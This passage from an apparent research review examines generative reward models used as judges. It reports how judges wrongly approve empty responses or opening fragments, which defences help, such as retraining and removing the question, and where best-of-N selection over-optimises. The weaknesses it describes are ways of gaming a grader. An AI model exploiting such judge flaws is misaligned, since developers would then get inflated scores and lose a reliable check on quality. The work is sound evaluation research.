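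Retraining almost eliminated the problem. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of each of 20,000 generated solutions, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary graded answers. None of the fragments matched the ten test responses, so the judge had generalised beyond the phrases in its training data. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, against 0.91 for the judge trained without the fragments. Most of the improvement, from 12.6 to 1.1 per cent, came from the ordinary graded answers alone.

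Written reasoning did not reliably reduce the judges' errors. When the judges reasoned first and took a majority of five verdicts, the average error rate of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 66.8 to 50.9 per cent, but that of the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 12.6 to 40.4 per cent. On school-level word problems, the smaller model's rate rose from 12.8 to 87.6 per cent. If a judge approves an empty response in most of its samples, the majority vote approves it too. Zhang and colleagues got better results from reasoning and repeated sampling, but they had trained their verifier to write out its checks and tested it on full solutions.

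Leaving the question out of the judge's input worked better for mathematics. When the larger Qwen model was given only the response and the reference answer, its error rate on the word problems dropped from 87.6 per cent to zero. One possible reason is that the judge can no longer solve the problem itself and then credit the response with that solution. This defence needs a reference answer, which a system answering new questions does not have.

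The danger is smaller for best-of-N than these rates suggest. A language model that has not trained against the judge rarely writes an empty response, and an empty response must still outrank the real answers to be selected. If the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, however, an empty response could tie with the correct answers. The experiment did not include scalar reward models, so it doesn't show that generative judges are more vulnerable than scalar ones.

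### What the written reasons are worth

A scalar score does not show why a response won. A generative reward model writes out its criteria, so a developer can notice, for example, that it is rewarding politeness in answers to maths questions, and change its instructions.

Good criteria also improve accuracy. Without its written principles, DeepSeek-GRM's average across the benchmarks fell from 69.9 to 67.5 per cent. In an earlier trial, Liu and colleagues tested Gemma 2, the model they built DeepSeek-GRM from, on RewardBench's Chat Hard pairs. Its accuracy was 59.1 per cent without principles, 64.0 per cent with its own principles, and 68.0 per cent with principles filtered to keep those that had led GPT-4o to the right verdict. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unfiltered principles. The filter required knowing which response was better, so a developer could not apply it to new prompts.

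Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Reward Modeling via Synthetic Criteria Preference Learning*, found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged more accurately when it combined verdicts on up to nine criteria, gaining 11.6 per cent on reasoning tasks. But when they fine-tuned it on its own written judgements, accuracy fell. They attribute this to uncorrected mistakes that accumulate over a long text. When they kept only judgements that agreed with both the majority of samples and the human label, accuracy rose 2.8 points above that of their starting model.

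A reward model can therefore reach a right verdict for wrong reasons, and a readable explanation does not prove how the model made its choice. The explanation is most useful when a person or a program can check its individual claims, such as the hours and minutes in the Carol problem.

Sampling a judge repeatedly also gives a rough measure of its uncertainty, whereas a scalar model would need an ensemble to provide one. If the judge approves a response in 17 of 32 samples, the developer can send that response to a person or a stronger judge. This catches responses that split the judge's samples but misses responses like E, which the judge approves almost every time.

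Generative reward models are still influenced by surface features. They too lost accuracy in the tests that reworded or reformatted text, and *RightDiff* (2026) describes general-purpose judges without a structured procedure as prone to stylistic shortcuts. A generative model trained on the same preference pairs as a scalar model can learn the same bias toward length and layout, and then write a plausible justification for it.

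Written judgement also does not remove errors among the highest scores, because a large enough pool may contain a rare response that the judge overrates in every sample. The best-of-N results for generative models mostly use 32 responses or fewer, and the largest pools in Montgomery and colleagues' comparison had 128. In the gold-model experiments, the clearest falls in true reward appeared only with thousands of responses. Testing that range would take a lot of compute, since 10,000 responses with 32 checks each would require 320,000 written checks per prompt.

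The compute that a generative judge needs also keeps N small in practice, which gives some protection against over-optimisation. A developer could avoid running the judge on a large pool by using a scalar model to reduce the pool to a shortlist. But the judge could then choose only among the responses that the scalar model had scored highest, including those it had overrated.
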